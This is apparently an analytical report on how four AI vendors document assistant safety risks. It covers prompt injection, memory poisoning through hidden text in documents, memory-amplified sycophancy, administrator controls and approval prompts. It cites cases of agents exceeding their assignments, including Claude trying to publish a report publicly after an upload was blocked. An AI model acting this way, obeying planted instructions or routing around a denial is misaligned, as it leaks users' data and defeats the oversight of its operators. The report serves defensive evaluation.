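An assistant can also do harm without an attacker, by misunderstanding a request. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork covers this risk in the most detail. Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and manages files in a person's Microsoft account. It runs on Anthropic's models but is a separate product from Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

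Microsoft warns that Copilot Cowork may misinterpret vague instructions and take actions the user didn't intend. The company tested whether the agent used the right recipients, dates and file names, and whether someone could manipulate it into emailing the wrong people, acting without approval or exceeding its permissions. Microsoft ran these tests with the product's safeguards in place, so the results would show how the whole product behaves, which OpenAI's prompt injection scores for ChatGPT agent do not. But Microsoft doesn't report its results and describes only what good and bad ones would look like.

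The main safeguard is a preview that the user must approve before any sensitive action. Microsoft writes that this "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". Two features described in the same card make that doubtful. A user can select "Don't ask again" for one type of action for the rest of the conversation, and so may consent to emails they have never seen. Users can also schedule prompts to run automatically, and Microsoft does not explain who approves a sensitive action when no one is present.

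OpenAI's whitepaper has a similar conflict. OpenAI writes in one section that ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before external write actions, then two pages later describes looser settings under which ChatGPT does not always ask for it. An administrator can resolve the conflict by checking the settings, but a compliance officer who read only the first passage would think the product was more cautious than it may be.

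OpenAI requires human approval of workspace agents' write actions by default but lets the person who builds the agent change this. It advises administrators to plan for review, rollback and incident response before they deploy agents that can write to other systems. It doesn't describe what kinds of incidents to plan for, so customers have to infer the hazards from the list of controls.

Anthropic is more specific about when its agent is hard to supervise. It tells users not to expect to check every command. Scheduled tasks run while nobody is watching, so it advises against scheduling anything that opens sensitive files, sends messages or makes purchases. When Claude clicks and types on the user's own screen, no barrier separates the agent from the user's apps, and a link in one app may open another app that the user never allowed. In "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing checks Claude's actions,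 though Claude still asks before permanently deleting a file.

This advice is useful but leaves much of the work to the user. Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases, messages and scheduled tasks. It doesn't say whether that includes a payment an attacker tricked Claude into making, which the person in its $1,000 example would want to know.

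Anthropic suggests that people who let Claude control their screen begin with low-stakes tasks and build trust gradually, as they would with a new colleague. Starting small limits the damage from early mistakes, but a short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. An agent that mishandles one task in ten would still complete 20 in a row correctly about 12% of the time, and one that mishandles one in 1,000 would do so 98% of the time. Only large-scale testing could distinguish the second agent from a perfect one.

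The remaining documents cover autonomous action only in particular circumstances. Anthropic's rules for connector developers require explicit user confirmation for irreversible or high-consequence actions in high-risk fields, such as finance, law, medicine and insurance. An ordinary email connector could fall outside this rule. Microsoft warns in the Copilot card that an agent that can operate a browser or desktop may increase security or privacy risks. It recommends that customers restrict which sites the agent can visit and assess how people use it. Google discusses unauthorized actions that result from attacks, but not those that happen by mistake.

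### Misuse by the customer's own staff

Suppose an employee wants to harass a colleague. He asks an assistant connected to the company's calendars, messages and shared files where she will be each evening this week and what she has told people about her health. If he is allowed to see all of that information, permissions won't stop him. A filter for harmful content may not stop him either, because the request contains no violent or hateful language.

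The four vendors do not discuss a case like this in these documents. An employer can inspect logs and discipline people, so it could argue that staff misconduct is its own responsibility. But it still needs to know whether the assistant would help the harasser, because the assistant can do in a minute what might have taken the harasser days. A vendor can test this, as OpenAI did when it measured how often ChatGPT agent refused tasks that invade privacy.

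Microsoft covers misuse most fully. Its Copilot card lists output related to self-harm, violence, biosecurity and illegal activities as risks, and describes automated classifiers that flag such content in prompts and responses. Its security guidance also describes filters meant to stop people from using Copilot for ransomware and other malware. Copilot blocks malicious prompts from users and instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft has connected Copilot to Defender, its security software, so that security teams can see these attempts, which they could not do before.

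These controls target dangerous subjects and known tricks. According to Microsoft, Copilot's protection against harmful content covers sexual material, violence, hate speech, fairness concerns and self-harm. Users can turn it off within a conversation if an administrator allows it, which makes sense for someone summarizing a report of a violent incident. Even when the protection is on, it might miss the harasser's request because the request might not fit any of the five categories.

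Microsoft also asks customers to avoid uses that could affect a person's legal status or access to employment, housing or credit. This would apply to a manager who has Copilot decide which employees to dismiss. Microsoft doesn't describe a control that would enforce this request.

Google's white paper addresses protection from "malicious use" mainly by describing defenses against outside attackers. One exception is the detection of jailbreaks, or attempts to bypass the model's safety training, which can come from the user. In a help page for users, Google also counts direct queries as prompt injection. Its defenses may therefore catch an employee who tries to trick Gemini, but the harasser doesn't need to trick the assistant if it handles his questions as ordinary searches.

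In its whitepaper, OpenAI treats employees mainly as a possible source of data leaks. It stops them from connecting company systems to personal ChatGPT accounts and advises administrators to look for unexpected patterns of data access. Such reviews could uncover the harasser, but only after the assistant had helped him. OpenAI says little about misuse of the model itself beyond stating that training has made it more resistant to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

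A curious employee might also misuse a workspace agent, for example by using a Slack agent's shared connection to read something his own account cannot open. OpenAI lets administrators decide who may publish agents with shared connections, but it presents this as ordinary access management and does not explain the danger.

Anthropic addresses misuse by the person instructing Claude by referring readers to a separate usage policy for agents. A usage policy can prohibit certain uses and gives a vendor grounds to close an account, but a buyer can't use it to learn how often the assistant would help someone who broke the rules.

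### Influence on the user

In these documents, none of the four vendors discusses whether its assistant might unduly influence the person using it. Microsoft comes closest with its warnings about overreliance, in which people accept incorrect answers because the mistakes are hard to notice. It lists financial loss and psychological harm among the possible consequences, and tries to reduce the risk with disclaimers and references to sources. Someone who relies too heavily on an assistant is probably easier to influence, but an assistant could also pressure a person with accurate information, which a reference to the source would not prevent.

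OpenAI warns in its whitepaper of a related risk, that a custom app from an outside developer could show people a misleading panel that encourages them to do something unsafe. It requires panels in custom apps to identify their developer and restricts which servers they can contact.

A panel can also send the model short messages that don't appear in the visible conversation. OpenAI calls these "whispers" and intends them for practical details, such as which filter the user has selected. It treats them as untrusted, applies the same safety monitoring as for ordinary prompts, and does not let them carry out actions directly. A shopping app might still use whispers to make ChatGPT favor a more expensive product, and the recommendation would look like the assistant's own advice. OpenAI does not mention this possibility or report testing for it.

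Google promises not to sell business customers' content or use it to target advertising. This removes one commercial motive for steering users, but the promise doesn't cover how the assistant behaves.

### Coverage by document

The table below shows whether each vendor names each hazard and describes a control for it, the first two of the yardstick's five questions. "Both" means the vendor does both. There is no column for undue influence by the assistant because no vendor names that hazard or describes a control for it.

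| Document | Misuse by the user | Prompt injection | Autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, app whitepaper (June 2026) | Both, for jailbreaks only | Both | Both |
| OpenAI, workspace agents overview (April 2026) | Neither | Neither | Control only |
| Anthropic, Claude Cowork safety page | Neither | Both | Both |
| Anthropic, connector terms | Neither | Neither | Both, in high-risk fields |
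| Google, white paper (April 2025) | Both, for jailbreaks only | Both | Neither |
| Google, Privacy Hub (October 2026), with the administrator page on threats | Neither | Both | Both, if an attacker causes it |
| Microsoft, Copilot card (February 2026) | Both | Hazard only | Both, for browser and desktop control |
| Microsoft, Copilot security guidance | Both | Both | Both, if an attacker causes it |
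| Microsoft, Copilot Cowork card | Both | Both | Both |

The scores are generous. OpenAI's whitepaper gets a "Both" for misuse because of a single phrase about jailbreaks, and the Copilot card is counted as covering prompt injection because Microsoft lists "indirect jailbreak", another name for the attack, among its tests. Even so, the table shows that vendors write about more than data protection. All four name prompt injection somewhere and describe defenses against it. A buyer's impression depends heavily on which document she opens, since OpenAI and Anthropic each have one that covers the subject and one that omits it.

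For these risks, none of the nine entries contains an answer to any of the remaining three questions, which cover the measured effect, a judgment of the residual risk, and a date or event that will prompt a revision. The vendors come closest to estimating how much risk remains with Anthropic's "non-zero" and Google's "majority".

The documents don't measure the vendors' data protection controls either, but the vendors can cite independent audits of them. Google's white paper has a table comparing Gemini's certifications with those of Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, but it doesn't compare how well the three products resist hostile emails. Google also interprets one certificate too broadly, as covering behavior. It writes that ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, certifies that Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly".

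Some evidence on behavior may be available elsewhere. Microsoft hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot across its office products, partly for common weaknesses in software built on language models. Microsoft reports that it resolved the findings, and customers can download a vulnerability assessment from its Service Trust Portal. A buyer should check what the assessment measured before treating it as an answer to the question about effects, because a list of repaired flaws is useful but doesn't show how often the products would withstand new attacks.

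It is also uncertain how far evidence about Copilot applies to the agents that customers build with it. AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* records Microsoft's claim of "extensive red team testing" for Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which experts try to make the product fail. For the agents themselves, it lists "None found" under both guardrails and containment. That entry predates the 2026 application cards, but the later Copilot card still refers readers to other documents for the use of AI in agents.

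The vendors revise their documents but don't commit to doing so when a risk changes. Microsoft comes closest. It promises to add information about emerging risks "as they become available", but doesn't set a date or name an event that would prompt an update. Its application card for Copilot replaced an earlier transparency note in February 2026. Microsoft may have revised or renamed that card since then, because its November note for individual users directs organizations to a card called "Microsoft Copilot (for organizations)" (Microsoft, 2026).

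Google keeps the most detailed public record of changes, with 15 dated updates to its Privacy Hub since it published the page in December 2024. It added the question about malicious content and prompt injection in May 2025 and revised the answer in June. The list shows no later change to that answer, although Google has since updated what the page says about data retention, user feedback, search logs and files shared with outsiders.

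## What memory documentation covers and leaves out

When an assistant has memory, one mistake or attack can keep causing harm for months. On their memory pages, vendors explain at length how to view and delete what an assistant remembers, but they say much less about how false memories could get in or how memory changes the assistant's answers.

### How an assistant remembers

With this kind of memory, the model itself stays the same, while software around it stores text about the user and later adds some of that text to the model's input, alongside the user's new question.

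Suppose a project manager mentions that her product launch may move from May to June. The software can save a short fact about the launch date, separately from the chat. It can also add the date to a running summary of everything she has discussed, or leave it in the old chat and search for it when she next asks about the launch. The saved fact may be false, the summary may turn "may move" into "has moved", and the search may bring up an irrelevant detail.

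Most products combine these methods. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT stores saved memories apart from the chat history and also keeps a broader summary that it continually updates. Claude used to summarize a person's chats after they ended. Since August 2026 it has saved individual topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. It can also search old chats. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on work data and usage signals as well as chats. Microsoft (2025) notified administrators that Copilot would also create memories from emails and meetings.

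Users can't always tell what the software has added to the model's input. In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison found that ChatGPT automatically put details of previous conversations at the start of every new one, while Claude looked them up in searches the user could see. He preferred Claude's approach because he wanted to know what went into the input and anticipate its effect. ChatGPT can now list sources below a response, such as a past chat or an email, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

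### Viewing and deleting memories

The pages cover data protection best, although the rules differ considerably between vendors. The Anthropic column below draws on *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The Google column draws on the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it, which cover personal accounts. Work and school accounts may have different terms.

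| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users see what the assistant remembers? | Yes, in a summary that may omit details | Yes, in a full list by topic | Yes, in a summary, if they are eligible |
| Does deleting a chat remove what the assistant learned from it? | Not if ChatGPT saved a separate memory | No | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize answers |
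| Does the assistant remember sensitive subjects? | It can, if the user shares them | Not by default | It may use them to personalize answers |
| Can users have a chat without memory? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that Google's new summary sorts details into categories such as work and relationships and includes a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the US, but it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the US.

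Deleting a memory completely can take several steps. A ChatGPT user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first shared the information, and any copies in uploaded files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Google has human reviewers read some chats, and it keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them.

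On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, it turns the newer version of memory off by default. It also gives a specific warning that a hospital can act on, telling customers not to enter protected health information when using the feature because the agreement that covers that data excludes it.

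Microsoft tells administrators that Copilot stores memories in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox, where they are subject to the same security and compliance policies as other mailbox data. This is a reasonable way to keep memories confidential, but encryption and access rules don't detect whether a memory is false.

### Defaults and off switches

Several vendors turn memory on by default. Microsoft tells administrators they need to act only if they want Copilot memory off. Google had past-chat memory on by default when it introduced the setting in Canada, but in the EU and UK it cites the user's consent as its legal basis for Memory.

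What a setting covers can also expand after an administrator first considers it. Microsoft planned to begin the general release of memory based on chat history in mid-September 2026, after a preview that started in November 2025. Existing administrator settings carried over, so a company that had left memory on could receive the expanded version without making a new decision.

Anthropic has changed its rules for business customers even more. In a version of its help page from around August 2026, Anthropic wrote that memory was off until a workspace owner turned it on, and that turning it off later would immediately and permanently delete everyone's memories.

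The organization-wide memory setting is now on by default. In most organizations created since October 31, 2026, memory also starts on for each member, while members of older organizations have to turn it on themselves. When an owner turns memory off, Claude stops using the stored memories but keeps them, and can use them again if the owner turns memory back on. Members can't view or delete the stored memories while memory is off.

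Keeping the data makes sense because an owner could otherwise delete months of useful context for the whole company with one click. But an administrator who based a deletion policy on the August page would now be wrong about what the switch does.

Google has made a similar change to how long it keeps chats. In October 2026, it told users that it kept new chats for 72 hours if they had turned off the setting that saves their activity. In November, it announced that it would keep such chats for around two months, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. The same update lets people keep their chat history without allowing Google to train on it. Someone who had read only the October notice would not know about either change.

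### False memories planted by an attacker

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarize a supplier's brochure. Hidden text in the brochure leads the assistant to save a memory that her company has already approved this supplier. A month later, she asks for a shortlist of suppliers, and the assistant puts that one first. The new conversation contains no hostile document, so there is little for her or a filter that scans incoming content to detect.

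In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of delayed attack. They used documents, web pages and code repositories to try to get assistants to store invented facts about the user. They checked whether the assistant saved the false memory, whether it retrieved it in a later conversation, and whether the memory influenced what the assistant did next.

Assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved the planted memories up to 99.8% of the time, and those running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 up to 95%. When an assistant later retrieved a planted memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

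An attack has to succeed at all three stages, so its overall chance of success in a later conversation is:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acts, if retrieved)

If an assistant saved the memory 99.8% of the time, retrieved it in half of later conversations and acted on it in 60% of those, the attack would succeed in about 30% of later conversations. If it acted on the retrieved memory 89% of the time, the attack would succeed in about 44%. The retrieval rate is an assumption, and the rates for saving and acting on the memory may come from different models, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates for any product.

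Even a low retrieval rate may not offer much protection, because the assistant can retrieve a stored memory in any new conversation. If it did so in only one conversation in ten, the memory would still have about an 88% chance of coming up at least once in 20 conversations. An attacker has to plant the memory only once, whereas one who relies on hostile emails has to keep sending them. In practice, retrieval depends on the subject, so a false memory about suppliers may come up whenever the employee discusses purchasing and almost never otherwise.

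The study shows that the attack is feasible, but its percentages do not apply directly to ChatGPT, which adds OpenAI's own memory software and filters to the model. OpenAI has also released newer models since the study.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) looks at memory poisoning more broadly. It identifies four channels through which content can enter an agent's memory and nine weaknesses in the model, the agent's instructions or the software design that make those channels exploitable. It also sorts the possible attacks into six classes and introduces a benchmark, MPBench, to test them.

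Agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. Vendors therefore face a trade-off, because an assistant that remembers more without being asked is also more convenient. Anthropic's switch to saving topics during a chat may have made Claude easier to exploit, though that depends on what Claude saves as well as how often.

Dash and colleagues also found that existing defenses against prompt injection did not cover memory poisoning. One likely reason is that a planted memory can look like an ordinary fact. A filter may catch a sentence that tells the assistant to send a password to a stranger, but "the user's company has approved this supplier" contains no obvious command. The general statements about prompt injection defenses in most of the connector documents are therefore weak evidence that memory is protected.

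OpenAI's memory page doesn't mention memories planted by an attacker, and neither do Google's answers about memory. Anthropic writes in one sentence of its help page that it applies safeguards and conducts evaluations on memory "to help keep users safe", without naming any attack. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory off, it was concerned that an attacker might extract memories, not plant them.

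The privacy controls help users clean up after an attack. A Claude user can find and delete a false topic in the list, and a Gemini user with access to the new summary can check when an entry changed. But the user has to suspect something first. Anthropic describes a notice that appears when Claude saves a sensitive topic, such as a health condition, but does not describe one for a supplier's name.

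Someone who discovers that a document was malicious might delete the chat in which she opened it. The planted memory would remain in Claude, and could remain in ChatGPT as a separate saved memory. If an owner turned off Claude's memory for the whole organization, the planted memory would stop doing harm, but it could return when the owner turned memory back on. Deletion rules therefore matter for security as well as privacy, although the vendors present them mainly as privacy information.

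Anthropic designed Claude not to save anything to memory from a chat in which it has used the person's linked financial accounts. Applying the same rule to chats in which Claude has read a document from a stranger could reduce the risk. Memory would then be less useful, since many ordinary work chats involve such documents, but a cautious company might accept that.

### Memory and sycophancy

Undue influence can occur without an attacker, because an assistant that knows what a person believes can more easily tell her what she wants to hear. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A manager who has spent weeks explaining why her plan will work may get a more flattering review of it from an assistant that remembers those conversations.

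*OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, divides sycophancy into three types. An assistant may accept a user's factual mistake, always take her side in a moral or social dispute, or confirm a memory that doesn't exist, for example by agreeing that she once said her budget had been approved. To test for the third type, the researchers created plausible but false versions of stored memories and had a language model write questions based on them. An assistant that fails this test could lead a user to trust a false record of her own work.

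*PersistBench* (2026) includes a direct test of whether memory makes sycophancy worse. Five models, including the best and worst performers from the paper's main sycophancy test, answered 200 queries twice, once with the user's memories and once without. Another language model judged all the answers.

Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in every model, but the models still failed about 30% of the time on average. Memory therefore appears to amplify an existing tendency rather than create it. The judge had access to the user's memories even when the model did not, so it may have marked some answers as sycophantic because they matched a belief the model had never been given. If so, the 30% is too high and memory's true effect is larger than measured.

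*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested whether any long record of a person's opinions has the same effect as a memory system, by comparing models that used one with models that received the earlier chats instead. Across three memory systems and five models, the memory systems produced more sycophancy than the chat history did. The step in which software extracts memories from a conversation substantially increased it. The reason may be that a short note records the user's belief but drops the doubts and counterarguments that surrounded it in the original chat.

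*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to greater agreement with users, but not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model builds profiles poorly. Information about the user did not increase sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT 5.1 either, though the researchers caution that other ways of personalizing the model might. They also stress that an assistant can consider how a person sees herself and still give constructive advice.

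These differences make general research a poor substitute for a vendor's own results. A buyer who reads all four studies will know that memory can make an assistant more sycophantic, but not whether it does so in the product she is considering. The vendor could find out by running the same questions with memory on and off, as *PersistBench* did.

Neither OpenAI's memory page nor Google's answers about memory discuss sycophancy. Some privacy settings may reduce it anyway. Claude doesn't save a person's politics, religion or health by default, so it has less to draw on when those subjects come up. But the default doesn't cover the manager's faith in her plan, which is ordinary work information. If she wants a franker opinion, she can turn memory off for one chat, though the *PersistBench* results suggest she should still expect some flattery.

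### Anthropic's account of its tests

Anthropic has gone further than the others in publicly acknowledging these risks. When it introduced memory to business customers in September 2025, it wrote that the feature raised new safety considerations and that it would keep testing before releasing it more widely. On October 23, it extended memory to individual subscribers on its Pro and Max plans. An update to *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025) reports "extensive safety testing" before that expansion.

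Anthropic's tests covered sensitive topics related to wellbeing and whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations, make Claude too accommodating, or help people get around its safeguards. Being too accommodating is close to sycophancy, and getting around safeguards is a form of misuse. Anthropic found areas where Claude's responses "needed refinement" and adjusted how memory worked.

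Anthropic did not include or link to its testing methods or results in the announcement. Readers can't learn how many conversations it tested, how often memory made Claude's answers worse, what the company changed, or how much the changes helped. They have only its conclusion that the revised feature allows Claude to respond helpfully and safely. Against the yardstick's five questions, Anthropic names the hazards and mentions a control in general terms, but gives no measurement and no reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

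Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* makes the tests sound more reassuring than they were. It reports that Anthropic ran them "to confirm" that memory would not cause these problems, but Anthropic says it looked for problems and found some. Those findings suggest that the tests were worthwhile, and they make the missing figures more important.

Anthropic publishes this kind of evidence in other contexts. Its post on protecting users' wellbeing includes Claude's results on evaluations of sycophancy and of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A buyer would learn much more from comparing such scores with memory on and off than from the October statement.

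The October tests also covered an older version of memory, which Anthropic has since rebuilt. In August 2026, it merged Claude's chat memory with Claude Cowork's, and it has made further changes.

| | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How Claude saves memories | In a summary of past chats | As separate topics, during the chat |
| Where Claude uses them | In chat | In chat and in Cowork tasks that run in the cloud |
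| What happens to memories from a project | They stay within that project | Claude can also use them elsewhere, unless the user keeps them separate |
| How Claude treats sensitive subjects | Anthropic designed memory to avoid them | Claude leaves most of them out unless the user opts in |

In 2025, Anthropic described the boundaries between projects as a "safety guardrail" that kept sensitive conversations contained. Since the change to projects, a team that created a separate project for a confidential acquisition, for example, has to adjust a setting to keep that project's memory fully separate.

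The merger with Cowork probably matters most for safety. A false memory from a chat can now influence an agent that acts on the user's behalf, and something the agent reads during a task can affect later chats. Anthropic's announcement of the merger explains how to view, edit and delete memories, and lists subjects that Claude will never save, such as criminal history and immigration status. It reports no safety tests of the combined system. Users can choose to run a Cowork task without memory, but only before it starts.

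## Whether administrator controls reduce the risk

A company that can't find test results for a connector can still restrict it. If administrator settings reliably prevented harm, customers could do without a risk report, because it would hardly matter how often the assistant misbehaved without those settings. Some settings prevent a particular harm almost completely, but others work only if an employee notices that something is wrong and clicks "Deny".

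### What each control does

Role-based access determines which employees can use a feature. In ChatGPT Enterprise, an administrator can give the Gmail app only to the sales team. This exposes fewer people to an attack but does not protect the sales team. In ChatGPT Business, administrators can only turn an app on or off for everyone. The "Disabled" label can also be misleading. OpenAI bundles apps and written instructions into plugins, and it says that members whose role shows a plugin as "Disabled" can still use it if it contains only instructions and the workspace has it enabled.

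Read and write switches limit what an app can do. An assistant that can't delete files won't delete one by mistake or because an attacker told it to. Some ChatGPT apps don't have these switches, so administrators must accept all of an app's actions or none. In April 2026, Anthropic added similar switches for individual connector tools, according to its *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. In July, it let its Microsoft 365 connector send email, but required approval from both a Microsoft administrator and a Claude administrator, according to its *Release notes*.

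Other controls restrict content. ChatGPT administrators can block whole shared drives in Google Drive, but not single folders, and can exclude Outlook emails with certain sensitivity labels. The email filter doesn't check labels inside attachments. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes a control that lets the customer's server inspect each prompt, and each response from a connected tool, before Claude receives it.

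Parameter constraints limit the details the model can put in a request, such as the address on an email. Approval prompts make the assistant wait for a person's decision. Logs record what happened, so they can help a company investigate and limit the damage, but they can't stop the first harmful action.

Software outside the model enforces the roles, switches and constraints, so a hidden instruction to the model can't override them. Customers can also check them without statistics from the vendor. For example, OpenAI advises administrators to save a content restriction and then try one permitted item and one blocked item. The argument that settings can replace a risk report is fairly strong for the harms these controls cover.

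### Limiting email to approved domains

OpenAI's example of a parameter constraint restricts the "to" field of an email tool's "send_email" action to addresses in domains the administrator has approved. OpenAI says the rule helps reduce the risk that prompt injection will cause the model to email unintended outside recipients. The model also receives the rule in advance, so it can explain the limit to the user instead of trying to send the email and failing.

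Suppose a company approves its own domain and that of its external auditor, and an attacker then tries to obtain its supplier invoices.

| What the assistant might do | Does the rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Email the invoices to the attacker | Yes |
| Share the invoice folder with the attacker through Google Drive | No, because that is a different tool |
| Email the auditor more data than the user allowed | No, because the auditor's domain is approved |
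| Email the salary file to all staff | No, because the staff addresses are approved |
| Delete the invoices | No, because it sends nothing |

The administrator can cover Google Drive with another constraint, which OpenAI also gives as an example. But the company needs a rule for every tool that could send data out, and it has to notice when a new app adds such a tool. Blocking one route may also lead the assistant to try another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. This can leak data even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked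 the attempt.

Anthropic's network settings for Cowork have a similar gap. An administrator can restrict which internet addresses Cowork may contact, but Anthropic warns that these limits don't apply to web search, web page fetching, connectors or Claude's Chrome extension. An administrator who approved only a few domains might reasonably think Cowork could reach nothing else.

Administrator controls have more difficulty preventing leaks to an approved recipient. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into the report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history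 shows that sending it would break the user's instruction. Removing the auditor from the approved list would prevent the leak, but the agent could then no longer send the auditor the totals.

OpenAI suggests another constraint, which administrators can apply by restricting email search to messages from approved senders. This may protect more because it limits what the model reads, and would keep out most strangers' instructions. It would suit an internal finance team but not people in sales, recruitment or customer support, whose work depends on email from strangers. An attacker who took over an approved sender's account could still get instructions to the model.

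OpenAI marks parameter constraints as optional in its checklist but recommends them for higher-risk workflows. It tells customers to identify the actions that could create data-sharing, routing or write risks, and then to constrain those actions. Customers therefore have to work out the hazards before they can use the control well. A feature risk report would identify many of those hazards for them.

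### Defaults

Many administrators will leave settings as they find them, so the defaults matter as much as the options.

| | ChatGPT Business | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Cowork on Claude Team | Cowork on Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feature on at the start? | Yes | New workspaces start with selected apps on; other apps are generally off | Yes | Yes |
| Can the assistant act without asking a person? | Yes, for low-risk actions, unless another setting overrides this | Yes, for low-risk actions, unless another setting overrides this | Yes, in automatic approval mode, which is becoming the default | Yes, if the member chooses automatic approval; most new tasks start in manual mode |
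| Can members give a connector's write actions standing approval? | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI used to keep all apps off in Enterprise workspaces until an administrator enabled them. In its June 2026 whitepaper, it announced that from that summer new Enterprise and Edu workspaces would start with a set of its "most popular, enterprise-ready apps" enabled. Its help page still listed apps as off by default in July, according to a partly Malay copy titled *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*. The current English page describes the new default, which doesn't affect existing workspaces or healthcare customers. OpenAI advises administrators to review the list before they let other people in, and a careful customer can still turn every app off at that point.

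Smaller customers tend to get looser defaults. Google Drive's newer actions for documents, spreadsheets and slides are on by default in ChatGPT Business but off in Enterprise until an administrator enables them. Atlas had similar defaults. Cowork can run on Anthropic's servers by default for Team customers but not for Enterprise customers. Small companies are also less likely to have someone whose job is to check these settings.

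The current help pages also resolve the conflict in OpenAI's whitepaper over whether ChatGPT always asks before it changes something in another service. It doesn't. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads anything or makes a change.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only before a change.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve low-risk actions itself. Higher-risk ones "may require confirmation or be denied".
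- "Allow all actions" lets ChatGPT perform supported actions without further prompts.

Only the first two settings guarantee a prompt before every change, and the third applies when no other setting overrides it. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase. ChatGPT will therefore probably ask about most of the changes that would worry a buyer, but OpenAI doesn't promise that it will. An administrator who wants the whitepaper's stricter statement to be true has to choose one of the first two settings. The fourth isn't in the standard menu for a whole workspace, although some older workspace policies may differ. These settings don't govern workspace agents, whose builders decide when the agent must ask.

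Anthropic's defaults for Cowork let members use a mode called "Automatically approve", in which an automated check reviews actions instead of a person. But members can't give a connector's write tools standing approval unless an owner allows it, so they have to approve those tools again for each task. Anthropic exempts tools that the connector's developer has labeled read-only. Most custom connectors have no such labels, so members also have to approve harmless searches, which is cautious but gives them more routine prompts to click through.

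### How carefully people review approval prompts

An approval prompt works only if the person reading it can recognize a bad request and is paying attention. Hossain and colleagues tested whether people can recognize bad requests. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, which saw different amounts of information.

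| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

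People who saw an ordinary short prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. People given more information approved fewer, but they took about twice as long to decide and rejected slightly more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two groups was too uncertain to show that the new layout worked better. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and did not register their analysis in advance, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI says its approval card shows the app and the proposed action, which is closest to the first two versions.

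The volunteers knew that their job was to judge requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. Employees see far fewer unsafe requests, and they see them while trying to finish something else. Anthropic tested a situation closer to this in Claude Code, its coding agent. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study, and once per session it replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

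Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they approve carelessly, since most of the commands are probably safe. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when a decision seems important enough to read.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In the OpenAI forum post *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user who approves every update to a Notion workspace asked for a way to approve such updates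 permanently.

Writing rules in advance may not help much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what it was assigned to do, including reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was traveling. People who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of these seven, while those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

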